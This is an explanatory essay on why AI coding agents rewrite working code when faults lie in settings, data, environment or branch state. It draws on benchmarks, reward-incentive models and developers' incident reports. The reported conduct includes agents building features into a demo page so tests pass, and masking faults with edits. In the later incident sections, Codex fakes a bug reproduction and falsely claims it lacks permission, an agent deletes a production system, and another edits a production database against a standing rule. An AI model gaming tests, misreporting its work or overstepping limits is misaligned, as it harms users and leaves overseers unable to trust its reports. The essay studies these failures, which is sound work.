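# Why AI coding agents edit source code to fix configuration and data faults, and how to limit it

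## What it means to fix the code when the code is not at fault

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first agents to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. It cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualized spending on AI coding applications by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. Much of the work programmers give these agents is repair, where the request is to make an error stop.

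Sometimes the source code is correct and the error comes from something else, such as a wrong setting, a bad database record, a missing package or an outdated working copy. An agent that rewrites the code in such a case damages something that worked, even though the error message may well disappear.

### The loop and the harness

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's loop into three phases: gather context, take action and verify the result. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The sequence includes a source edit but no step for deciding whether the fault is in the source. It is only an illustration, though, and an agent could print the current settings before opening a source file.

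The model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, system instructions and permission rules. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* describe three layers. The model chooses a step, the harness checks it against policy and passes it to a tool, and the operating system carries it out. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. The harness also decides how much of the earlier conversation the model sees, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that updating the harness can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. In an example from the UT Austin slides, the software company LangChain raised an agent's score on a set of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by re-engineering the harness while keeping the same model.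 So when an agent makes a wrong edit, the cause may be the harness rather than the model.

OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting more tools. That message can be a question or a diagnosis, but in many cases the main output is the code the agent has written or edited by then.

What the agent can see also matters. Claude Code has access to the project's files, the terminal, the current branch and its recent history. A production server's settings and a live database's contents are often stored elsewhere, and the agent can reach them only if someone has connected it to them.

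### Five places where a fault can lie

The same source code can behave differently depending on four other things, one of which is configuration. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a set of rules for building web applications, defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deploys. A deploy is one running installation of a program, such as production, which customers use, or staging, which is a test copy. Configuration includes database addresses, passwords and hostnames, but not internal wiring that is the same in every deploy, which the rules leave in the code.

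The second is data, meaning the records a program reads. The third is the environment, meaning everything a program runs in apart from its own source, such as installed packages, services, credentials and the machine itself. It overlaps with configuration, since many programs read their settings from "environment variables". The last is the state of the branch, the line of development a programmer is working on. A stale branch lacks changes that colleagues have already merged into the main line.

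A non-code fault is an error caused by a problem in any of these four when the source code is correct. The error message often doesn't show which kind of fault it is. For example, an invoicing program might stop with `KeyError: 'currency'`, which Python raises when a record has no field of that name.

| Where the cause lies | Example | Right response | Tempting code edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A typing slip: the code asks for `currency`, but the field has always been `currency_code` | Correct the name | Rewrite the whole function around the slip |
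| Configuration | Staging's settings point to a retired version of the order service, which sends no currency | Correct the address | Assume US dollars when the field is missing |
| Data | One order, imported by hand, has no currency | Repair the record and find out how it got in | Skip every order that lacks a currency |
| Environment | The machine has an old version of a library that drops the field | Install the version the project specifies | Bypass the library and parse the raw reply |
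| Branch state | A colleague has already merged the code that adds the field | Bring the branch up to date | Write a second version of the same feature |

Most of the edits in the last column would look reasonable in review. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would find a sensible guard against a missing field, and would have to know about the retired order service to see anything wrong with it.

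Reports of this kind of confusion are easy to find. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a Thoughtworks developer describes an agent that responded to a failed build in Docker, a tool that packages a program with its environment, by changing the build's processor-architecture settings. The actual cause was a copied-in folder of packages built for the wrong architecture. The agent changed settings and left the program's logic alone, so a wrong diagnosis does not always lead to a source code edit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real working sessions, has a category for agents that misidentify the cause of a problem, for example by blaming the cache for a build failure in one particular file.

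A problem reported as a bug isn't always caused by faulty code. *Not All Bugs Are the Same* (2019) sorted 1,139 bug reports by root cause, and one of its categories was configuration problems, mostly outdated external libraries and wrong file paths.

### A timeout in the wrong unit

Suppose a web shop calls a payment service and stops waiting for an answer after a set time. The code reads that time in milliseconds from a setting named `TIMEOUT`. In production the setting is 30000, so the shop waits up to 30 seconds. In staging somebody typed 30, probably thinking of seconds, so the shop waits only 30 milliseconds and every test payment fails with a timeout error. A developer asks the agent to fix it.

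The agent runs the tests, gets the timeouts, and finds that the code treats `TIMEOUT` as milliseconds and that its value is 30. Thirty milliseconds is far too short a wait for a payment, while thirty seconds is normal, so all the evidence the agent has is consistent with the code using the wrong unit. The agent changes the code to treat the value as seconds and reruns the tests, which pass.

| | Wait in staging | Wait in production |
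|---|---|---|
| Before anyone touches anything | 0.03 seconds (fails) | 30 seconds |
| After the agent's code edit | 30 seconds (passes) | 30,000 seconds |
| After correcting staging's setting to 30000 instead | 30 seconds (passes) | 30 seconds |

The original mistake made staging's number a thousand times too small, and the edit makes the unit a thousand times larger, so the two errors cancel in staging. Production's number was correct, and the edit turns it into 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes, which is a thousand times too long.

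The mistake may not show on the day of the release, because a timeout of eight hours behaves the same as one of 30 seconds while the payment service answers promptly. If the service hangs, each waiting request holds its connection for up to eight hours, and the shop can run out of connections.

Adding more tests that read their settings from staging would not have caught this. Such tests calculated the wait using the old code and the value 30 before the edit, and the new code and the same value after it. Production uses the new code with the value 30000, which those tests never try. A unit test that supplied 30000 itself and expected a 30-second wait would have failed immediately, so the problem is specific to tests that read their settings from the deploy they run in.

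Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, note that existing testing techniques do not connect tests to the configuration used in production. They propose the "ctest", a software test that takes its settings from production or from a change about to go there. Ctests detected 96.9% of 64 real failures triggered by configuration. They were designed to test new settings against existing code. In the timeout case the code is new and the setting already exists, but a ctest can still run the two together. A ctest that loaded the existing value, 30000, and checked the length of the wait would expose the agent's edit.

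Checking the setting by itself can miss the fault, because a validator that looks only for positive whole numbers accepts both 30 and 30000. Sun and colleagues use the term "legal misconfigurations" for values that are valid in form and meaning but still produce unexpected behaviour. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) likewise has a class for a value that does not match what the program is required to do, separate from the classes for syntax errors and missing components.

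The agent's edit is an example of masking, a code change that removes the symptom but leaves the cause in place. Staging's setting is still 30, so any other program that reads it as milliseconds still fails. If a colleague later corrects the value to 30000, staging will wait 8 hours 20 minutes, and the correction will appear to have caused the problem.

Masking a fault with a code edit also affects more deploys than masking it with a setting would. The Twelve-Factor App distinguishes settings, which vary between deploys, from code, which does not. Correcting staging's setting changes only staging, while a source edit made to get staging working reaches every deploy with the next release.

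### When a code change is justified too

A bad setting sometimes does call for a code change. Sun and colleagues examine a failure in HBase, a database system, in which someone raised a setting from 0.1 to 2 when its legal range was 0 to 1, and performance suffered. That version of HBase did not check the range. The value needed correcting, and the program should also have rejected it.

In another of their cases, an operator of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets, made a valid configuration change by switching on an authorization check. The new setting sent the program down a path that contained an unknown bug. The setting triggered the failure, but the source was at fault, so putting the setting back would have left the bug in place. Drawing on hundreds of incidents, Sun and colleagues think that failures induced by configuration changes often have their root causes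 in the program. This complicates a simple rule such as "the setting changed and then it broke, so leave the code alone". But their experience comes from large services where people review and validate configuration changes, and they credit those practices with making trivial mistakes rare. A mistyped 30 in a small team's staging settings is more likely to get through.

A code change can also be justified in the timeout case. The program could refuse to start if `TIMEOUT` is below, say, 1,000. Or a developer could rename the setting `TIMEOUT_MS`, so that whoever fills it in can see the unit. (The command tool in Codex CLI has a parameter named `timeout_ms`, according to Bolin.) Unlike masking, the check doesn't break the deploys that were already right. Production still waits 30 seconds, and staging stops with a message about the bad value, which somebody then has to fix. The rename has the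 same result, provided someone also updates the name in each deploy.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Editing code to fix a fault that isn't in the code is one of several ways an agent can do more than it should. Researchers have measured the others far more often, and how much their results apply to the timeout case depends on how those behaviors differ from this one.

The timeout case has a real fault, but it lies outside the source code. Fixing it means changing something other than code, so the right patch (the set of file changes an agent submits) contains no executable code.

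An agent can also edit code that is already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code, as happens when a report is old or a colleague has solved the problem in parallel. The agents should have ended the task without changing executable code, but they made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases. The researchers attribute this to an action bias, a tendency to make a change when none is needed. The same bias would plausibly do harm in the timeout case, where the right fix also involves no code change. An agent that tries to reproduce an already fixed bug can see that it is gone, but the timeout error reproduces every time in staging, which gives the agent another reason to edit the code.

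Over-editing means changing more code than a real bug requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) show a function with a one-line boundary error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data conversions, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The source was at fault here, so the model was right to edit it, but it changed too much. Size alone is a poor measure of over-editing. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed blocks of agents' patches one at a time and reran the tests. On one of their two benchmarks, most of the extra edits were added tests. Their method would still count the agent's timeout edit as entirely necessary, because it treats a block of code as needed if the task's tests fail without it, and staging fails again without that edit.

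The fourth failure is taking an out-of-scope action during a harmless task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an action that the request doesn't permit, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something on the system or reads from a sensitive place such as stored keys. In the paper's leading example, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the only copy of the production passwords. The paper treats this as a question of authorization, separate from whether the agent is capable of the task. The timeout edit is usually authorized, because the developer asked for a fix and the file is part of the project, so a permission rule that stops the deletion would let the edit through. Conversely, an agent that diagnosed the timeout correctly and then changed the staging server's settings by itself might be overstepping. It could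 properly end the task by telling the developer which value to correct.

Most of the measurements that bear on the timeout case therefore come from related problems, namely code that is already fixed, real bugs with oversized repairs, and actions without permission. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer. It tested agents on projects with working code but an out-of-date instruction file, a text file of standing rules for the agent. Codex CLI rewrote the working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote the code to match the file. As in the timeout case, the fault lay outside the code and the agent changed the code anyway. But the file contained explicit instructions that were wrong, whereas a mistyped setting only makes a wrong edit look reasonable.

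## Why training and tools favour a code edit

No published experiment seems to have shown directly why coding agents change working code when the fault is in a setting or a record. The main theory concerns the tasks used to train agents. Others concern what an agent can see, how rarely it asks questions, and how readily it accepts the user's description of the problem. It helps to state what result would count against each theory.

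### How benchmark-style tasks score an edit

Laboratories train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Training needs so many rewards that a computer has to assign them, and for code the obvious way is to run tests. The best-known format for such tasks is SWE-bench, a benchmark made from problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub.

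*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) explains how a benchmark task works. The agent receives the code as it stood before a past change, along with a written description of the problem. It submits a patch, and the benchmark runs a fixed set of tests. If they pass, the task counts as resolved, though the project's maintainers might have rejected the patch.

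How the builders collected the tasks matters more for non-code faults. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the steps for SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human engineers checked. The builders started from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in open-source Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed at least one test file. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. The builders dropped any pull request that led to installation or runtime errors.

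These filters remove most non-code faults. If a user reports a crash and a maintainer replies that the user's settings point to the wrong server, nobody merges anything and the report never becomes a task. If the environment is broken, the builders discard the candidate. And because the chosen test fails until somebody changes the repository, an agent that submits nothing scores zero every time, however good its explanation. Correcting a setting on a staging server would also score zero, since the server is not part of the patch. (A settings file stored in the repository is different, because a patch can change it.)

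In this format, something in the repository always needs changing, so an agent trained only on such tasks would never see a case where it should stop without changing anything.

SWE-bench is a benchmark, but Shayanfar and colleagues note that a similar collection, SWE-Gym, was built for training. Published training methods reward passing tests or, in some cases, similarity to the reference patch, and an empty patch would score badly on either measure. Much less is known about how commercial agents are trained. Gloaguen and colleagues think the action bias probably comes from reinforcement learning dominated by tasks that require a change, but they cite research papers rather than a laboratory's account of its own training. According to Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, OpenAI has reported that leading models memorized many SWE-bench Verified problems.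 This doesn't show that the models were rewarded for solving those problems, because they could have learned the solutions from GitHub. The share of training tasks in which the right answer is no edit does not appear to be public for any major commercial agent.

### Agents build what the tests can observe

An experiment at Microsoft shows how strongly tests can shape an agent's work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a working data table written in React, a toolkit for web pages, to rebuild as a reusable library in Angular, a different toolkit. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests as it worked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its source. The tests ran against a demo page, because a library does nothing visible until a page uses it.

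The six runs without tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which later passed between 148 and 189 of the tests. When the agent had access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, the agent had written at least one major feature, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the library's resizing code. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one of the seven runs, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run whose demo used the library.

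Six of the 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that instruction, the agent using Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a working library in all three of its runs. The agent using GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in two of its three runs and never ran the tests in the third.

In the timeout case from the previous section, the tests check staging much as these tests checked the demo page. An agent that works towards what the tests check has no particular reason to consider production's value of 30000. But the demo page result comes from one construction task with two agents, and writing code was the right response to that task. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether training on test-based rewards caused the behaviour. The agent could see the tests while it worked, so it might have done the same without that training.

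### A small model of the incentive

A simple model illustrates the effect of scoring, though it doesn't describe any laboratory's actual rewards. Let *p* be the probability that the code is at fault, *s* the probability that an edit succeeds when the code is at fault, and *R* the reward for abstaining when it is not. A successful edit earns 1. A failed edit earns 0, as does abstaining when the code is at fault.

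On average, editing earns *ps* and abstaining earns (1 − *p*)*R*. Editing therefore pays better when *p* is greater than *R*/(*s* + *R*).

If *R* is 0, as in SWE-bench, editing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever *p*, the chance that the code is at fault, is above 0. If *R* is 1 and *s* is 0.7, the agent should abstain when *p* is below 1/1.7, or about 0.59. At *p* = 0.3, for example, the expected reward is 0.21 for editing and 0.70 for abstaining.

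The case with no reward for abstaining closely resembles one explanation of why chatbots make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that when only correct answers earn points, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. They argue that most benchmarks are scored this way and so teach models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

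A code edit can also mask a fault that lies elsewhere. Let *m* be the chance that an edit passes the tests when the code was not at fault. Editing now earns *ps* + (1 − *p*)*m*, and if *m* is at most *R*, the threshold falls to (*R* − *m*)/(*s* + *R* − *m*). The table keeps *s* at 0.7.

| Reward for correct abstention (*R*) | Chance that a masking edit passes (*m*) | Editing pays better when *p* is |
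|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | anything, including 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0 |
| 1 | 0 | above 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | above 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.9 | above 0.13 |

The second row is the worst case. Abstaining earns no reward and an edit has some chance of masking the fault, so editing has the higher expected reward even if the agent is certain that the code is correct.

In the timeout case, the agent's edit is sure to pass in staging, so *m* is 1. Even the full reward for abstaining would not be enough to discourage the edit, because the threshold would still be 0. A test that loaded production's value of 30000 would fail the edit, lowering *m* to 0 and raising the threshold back to 0.59. This kind of fault therefore needs both better tests and a reward for abstaining.

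The model shows only which habit a given reward would strengthen. An agent doesn't do these calculations before it edits. Changing *R* would have no effect if the code were at fault in every training task, because no agent could ever earn that reward. The training would need to include tasks in which the correct patch is empty.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ordinary SWE-bench-style tasks and the other on a mixture that included non-code faults and rewarded leaving the code alone. If both copies still edited code to fix bad settings at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against the scoring theory. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for coding agents.

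### Paying a model to abstain

Researchers have tried rewarding abstention in models that answer questions, but this has proved harder than the arithmetic implies. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold, because abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 0.5. In the coding model, with *s* at 0.7 and no masking, the scheme would make an agent stop whenever *p* was below about 0.71, so an agent that was 65% sure of a real bug would give up on it.

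*TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with difficulty, from +1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on those it always gets right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) likewise gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. Both schemes apply to any abstention, whereas *R* in the coding model applies only when the code is sound. A coding task could use this stricter rule if its builder knew where the fault was.

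Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards often lead a model to abstain on every question. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so when the model abstains on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this kind of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize errors.

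Evidence is mixed on how finely a trainer can adjust a model's tendency to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), however, the tendency changed abruptly. When abstaining and wrong answers both scored −1, models answered nearly every question. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 sharply reduced the number of questions they answered, but raising it further to 0 produced no steady trend.

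All of this concerns answering questions, which is very different from repairing a web shop. Still, a coding agent that learned to attribute every fault to the settings would not be useful either, so a laboratory would also need to include real code bugs in the training data.

### Does this kind of training make models abstain less?

The closest evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lacked necessary details, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Two "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working.

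Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, made it worse. Because these are successive copies of one model, comparing them gives better evidence for the scoring theory than comparing unrelated models. However, the last stage rewarded mathematics and following instructions, not repairing code. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also now old.

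*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of office-style tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for abstention.

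Models did worst in the conflicting evidence category, handling only 28% of pairs correctly. In one example, a file gives its version as 2024 but the official register lists 2025. This category is probably the closest match to the timeout case, where the staging and production values imply different units.

Liu and colleagues also report results that don't fit a simple version of the scoring theory. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Across model generations, the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly by getting better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. If test-based rewards inevitably produced an action bias, every family should have changed in the way GPT-5 and DeepSeek did. Some laboratories may now reward abstention, but the benchmark can't show that.

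*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested a narrower question by removing a tool each task needed, which made the tasks impossible. The best of nine models still wrongly carried on in 23.5% of them.

### What the agent can't see

A second theory is that agents favour code edits because they often can't see deployed settings or live data. If an agent reads ten source files and no settings, anything suspicious it finds will be in the source, and it may overestimate *p* for that reason alone. In the timeout case, an agent that could read the production setting of 30000 would have a strong reason to doubt that the code used the wrong unit.

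What an agent can access does affect whether it notices problems. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and the working environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left already-fixed code alone in 50% of cases, down from 65%. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with essential information missing. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

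But an agent can still fail after seeing the evidence. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool's output had shown the agent the problem. Fixation on an early diagnosis might explain some of these. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which answered problems even when their internal states indicated that the problems were unsolvable.

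An experiment could give agents read access to the deployed settings in some runs but not in others. If agents edited the code equally often in both cases, limited visibility could not be the main cause of those edits.

### Editing is easier than asking

To correct the setting in staging, the agent may need access it doesn't have, or an answer from someone who isn't available. It can edit a source file immediately, which could make it more likely to choose the edit, especially if it runs unattended.

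Yet agents rarely ask for missing information even when asking is easy, so the effort of asking can't explain much of their failure to ask. In *HiL-Bench*, the agent could question a simulated colleague with a single command, and every task contained several gaps that only the colleague could fill. On the software tasks, four leading models solved between 67% and 85% when they had all the information from the start. When they had to ask for it, the best solved about a tenth, and none asked about even half of the gaps.

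Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for well-aimed questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. The reluctance to ask therefore seems to come at least partly from training, although missing requirements differ from a mistyped setting. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives another reason to be wary of explanations based on effort. It describes a tendency towards "lazy refusal" in search agents, because refusing takes less work than searching. If agents simply took the easiest option, a coding agent would often stop without editing anything.

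The effort theory would be more plausible if agents asked more often as questions became quicker to answer, and much less plausible if the rate stayed the same.

### Taking the bug report at its word

A request to "fix the timeout bug" implies that the program is at fault. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents show "task-level sycophancy", meaning that they accept the premise of a bug report without checking it. The models tested in *AbstentionBench* had similar trouble with questions based on false assumptions.

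An experiment could test whether agents edit code because the request assumes the code is at fault. It would give them the same bad setting under two descriptions, one asking them to fix a bug in the payment code and the other asking why payments fail in staging. If agents edited the code equally often under both, the assumption would have little effect. Gloaguen and colleagues found that wording mattered a good deal when the code was already fixed. Agents made fewer needless edits when the instructions made "nothing to fix" an acceptable result to report.

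That finding also fits the scoring theory. In a SWE-bench-style task, the issue report is always right that the repository needs a change, so training on thousands of these tasks would probably teach a model to trust such reports.

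## Developers' accounts and pull-request records: what goes wrong and what it costs

Developers have published accounts of agents misdiagnosing faults, and a handful give enough detail to follow a fault from symptom to cause. These accounts leave out cases where an agent's edit hid a bad setting so well that the developer never noticed. Researchers can study pull requests by the hundred thousand, but nobody seems to have sorted them by whether the original fault was in the code.

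### A build that ran out of memory

In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, Thoughtworks developer Böckeler describes how her agent tried to fix a Docker build problem by changing the architecture settings, when a copied folder of packages was the cause. She says she caught the mistake quickly because she had met the same problem many times before. She considers such misdiagnoses among the less harmful agent errors because they are obvious and the bad changes will probably never be committed.

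Böckeler worried more about a second case, in which a Docker build stopped with a memory error and the agent raised the memory settings without asking why the build needed so much. She doesn't report what was using the memory, so the higher limit may have been a reasonable fix. She objects that this kind of fix postpones the problem until a colleague runs into it and has to work it out without knowing about the original change.

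Both cases show that agents misdiagnose build failures, but not that they prefer to edit code. The cases also date from March 2025, and the tools have changed a good deal since.

### Two days on a sidebar

*Post-Mortem*, published on the blog DiscoPosse, describes a web page whose sidebar appeared below the main content instead of beside it. This happened only on the developer's machine, while the same codebase worked in production, which suggested a local cause. Tailwind, a tool that generates a site's styling rules, was not producing the rules for multi-column layouts on that machine. The agent, working in the code editor Cursor, added more than 461 lines of styling and 157 lines of JavaScript to force the sidebar into place instead of looking at Tailwind's output.

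The developer then asked the agent to run the production code locally against the development database. If the sidebar still appeared in the wrong place, the cause was probably the local setup or the data; if not, it was probably the local code. But the agent copied the local code instead, including its own failed fixes, so the test couldn't distinguish between these causes. The agent eventually found that Tailwind's rules were missing, removed its earlier fixes and wrote a few styling rules by hand. The episode took about 16 hours.

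Even the last fix masked the fault, because the agent never established why Tailwind behaved differently on that machine. Its handwritten rules replace only some of what Tailwind should have generated, so the next page to use one of the missing layouts may well break in the same way. The agent called these rules "the real solution", although the lesson it drew from the episode was to make the local copy match production.

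All these details come from the agent, which wrote the post-mortem at the developer's request. It counts the final fix as 8 lines, but the code it prints has 11 non-blank lines. The error is trivial, but the 16 hours and the list of root causes come from the same source and may also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts inaccurate claims that agents made about their own work. The agent presented an observation or a guess as an established cause in 7.4% of the cases, and overstated completeness in 32.4%.

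### Missing time zones and duplicate concerts

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes the closest published match to a non-code fault followed by a harmful code edit. It comes from Zabriskie, a live-music app that Meiklejohn builds with several AI agents. Once a minute, a background task checks for concerts that have started and marks them as live, which notifies the people who signed up for them.

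When the feature launched on March 21, it marked nothing. The app ran on Alpine Linux, a small operating system that leaves out time-zone data by default. Without that data the program couldn't work out any local start times, so it skipped every concert and logged no errors. The right fix was to add one line to the Docker build file to install the data.

But a fix for the time-zone problem had also changed the database query so that it returned times as text. A later change to the program expected time values. The conversion failed silently, and no concert went live for two days. The environment fault needed only one line in a build file, and the unnecessary code edit caused a second outage. Meiklejohn doesn't say which agent wrote the workaround, or whether he asked for it.

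Missing data caused the next failure. On April 2, Meiklejohn found that the query ignored any concert without a start time or the map coordinates the program used to find its time zone. Of 684 scheduled concerts, 204 had no coordinates and 176 had no start time. An agent that was supposed to fill in the coordinates had earlier failed without reporting it. The new fix made the program assume New York time when coordinates were missing and 7 p.m. when the start time was missing.

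The code silently skipped concerts, which was a defect, so some change was justified. But the defaults still left the records wrong. For example, a Los Angeles concert that started at 8 p.m. but had no coordinates would go live at 5 p.m. local time.

The 7 p.m. default caused trouble the next evening. Cursor had written a script that added eight concerts under slightly different venue names, such as "St. Augustine Amphitheatre" instead of "The St. Augustine Amphitheatre". That evening's concert therefore appeared twice in the database, and the duplicate had no start time. The program assumed 7 p.m. and marked the duplicate as live half an hour before the real entry was due. People who had signed up for the real one got no notification. The old query would have skipped the duplicate because its fields were empty, so the duplicate would have been harmless without the 7 p.m. default, which was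 itself a workaround for a different data fault.

Meiklejohn took about 20 minutes to find the cause. The database held 288 duplicates. This time the repair deleted them and added a database rule to block new ones. It also changed the program to prefer the more complete record if duplicates appeared again.

### The state file on the old laptop

An agent can also diagnose a fault correctly and then do far more damage than a bad edit would. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code one evening with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers from a written description. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer when moving to a new one.

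The symptom was that Terraform was about to create a long list of resources that already existed. Grigorev asked why, and the agent correctly answered that Terraform was acting as if nothing existed. He stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to delete them. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder onto the new machine and pointed the agent to it.

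The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system of a different project, an online course platform. It then said it would clean up with `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev let it. The command deleted the platform's servers, its database and the automatic backups. He found out when he checked the platform and it was down. Amazon's support staff restored the database 24 hours later, including one table of 1,943,200 rows.

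In the *Fortune* article *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. Grigorev also says that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, and that he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He blames himself for letting an agent run such commands at all.

The agent edited no application code here, so the case is little evidence of action bias in source files. It does show a risk in letting the agent correct the setting itself, the obvious remedy for the timeout case, because an agent that can repair the live system can also delete it.

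### A bug reproduction that Codex made up

Developers often ask an agent to prove its diagnosis by reproducing the bug, but the proof can be false too. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls asking Codex in mid-2025 to find which commit within a range of dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a commit from after that range, then one or two others that were plainly wrong, and then a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

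Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from an automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was suspicious, so he tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial setup to produce the failure.

Luu doesn't give the true cause, but the bug was probably in the code, so this isn't a case of editing the wrong thing. It is still relevant because a developer who suspects a bad setting might accept a video like that as evidence that the setting is fine. Luu has since used agents more heavily. He reports that a pipeline at his company turns support tickets into proposed fixes, which people review, with no known false positives so far.

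### Stale branches and disabled checks

First-hand accounts of stale branches are harder to find. tianpan.co's *The Branch State Your Coding Agent Forgot to Check* (2026) describes a developer who switches branches in a second terminal while the agent keeps working from the file contents it read earlier. The scenario is a plausible illustration rather than a record of a particular incident.

*When the Watchdog Fights Your Fix* (2026) records a real incident in which a stale working copy undid a fix. Someone had pushed the fix from a separate copy of the project, and the main copy still held the old files. An automatic script ran into a conflict, committed everything in the main copy and silently reverted the fix. The script was following fixed steps, so no agent misdiagnosed anything.

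Pull-request records offer an indirect sign of the same problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which one of the most common reasons agents' pull requests went unmerged was that another pull request had already resolved the issue. Some of those agents may have been working from a stale branch, while others may just have been slower than a colleague.

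No developer seems to have published a first-hand account of an agent disabling certificate verification or input validation to work around a wrong setting. The closest evidence is a controlled test in *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), where some agents weakened certificate checks after harmless simulated errors.

### What one project's log can show

Meiklejohn's log of his agents' mistakes shows which failures recur. He began requiring the agents to log every mistake, and by April 2026 the log held 64 incidents. Of these, 31 are labelled "speed over verification", meaning that the agent shipped something without testing it, and 19 are labelled as cases where the agent knew a rule and broke it anyway. An incident can have several labels, so the counts for the five categories add up to 83.

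During a concert on April 2, Meiklejohn told the agent that the show was live and the app wasn't working. In one of the rule-breaking incidents, the agent then marked the concert as live directly in the production database, despite a standing rule against manual database changes. The edit gave users what they wanted, but it removed the only chance that evening to see whether the code fix worked.

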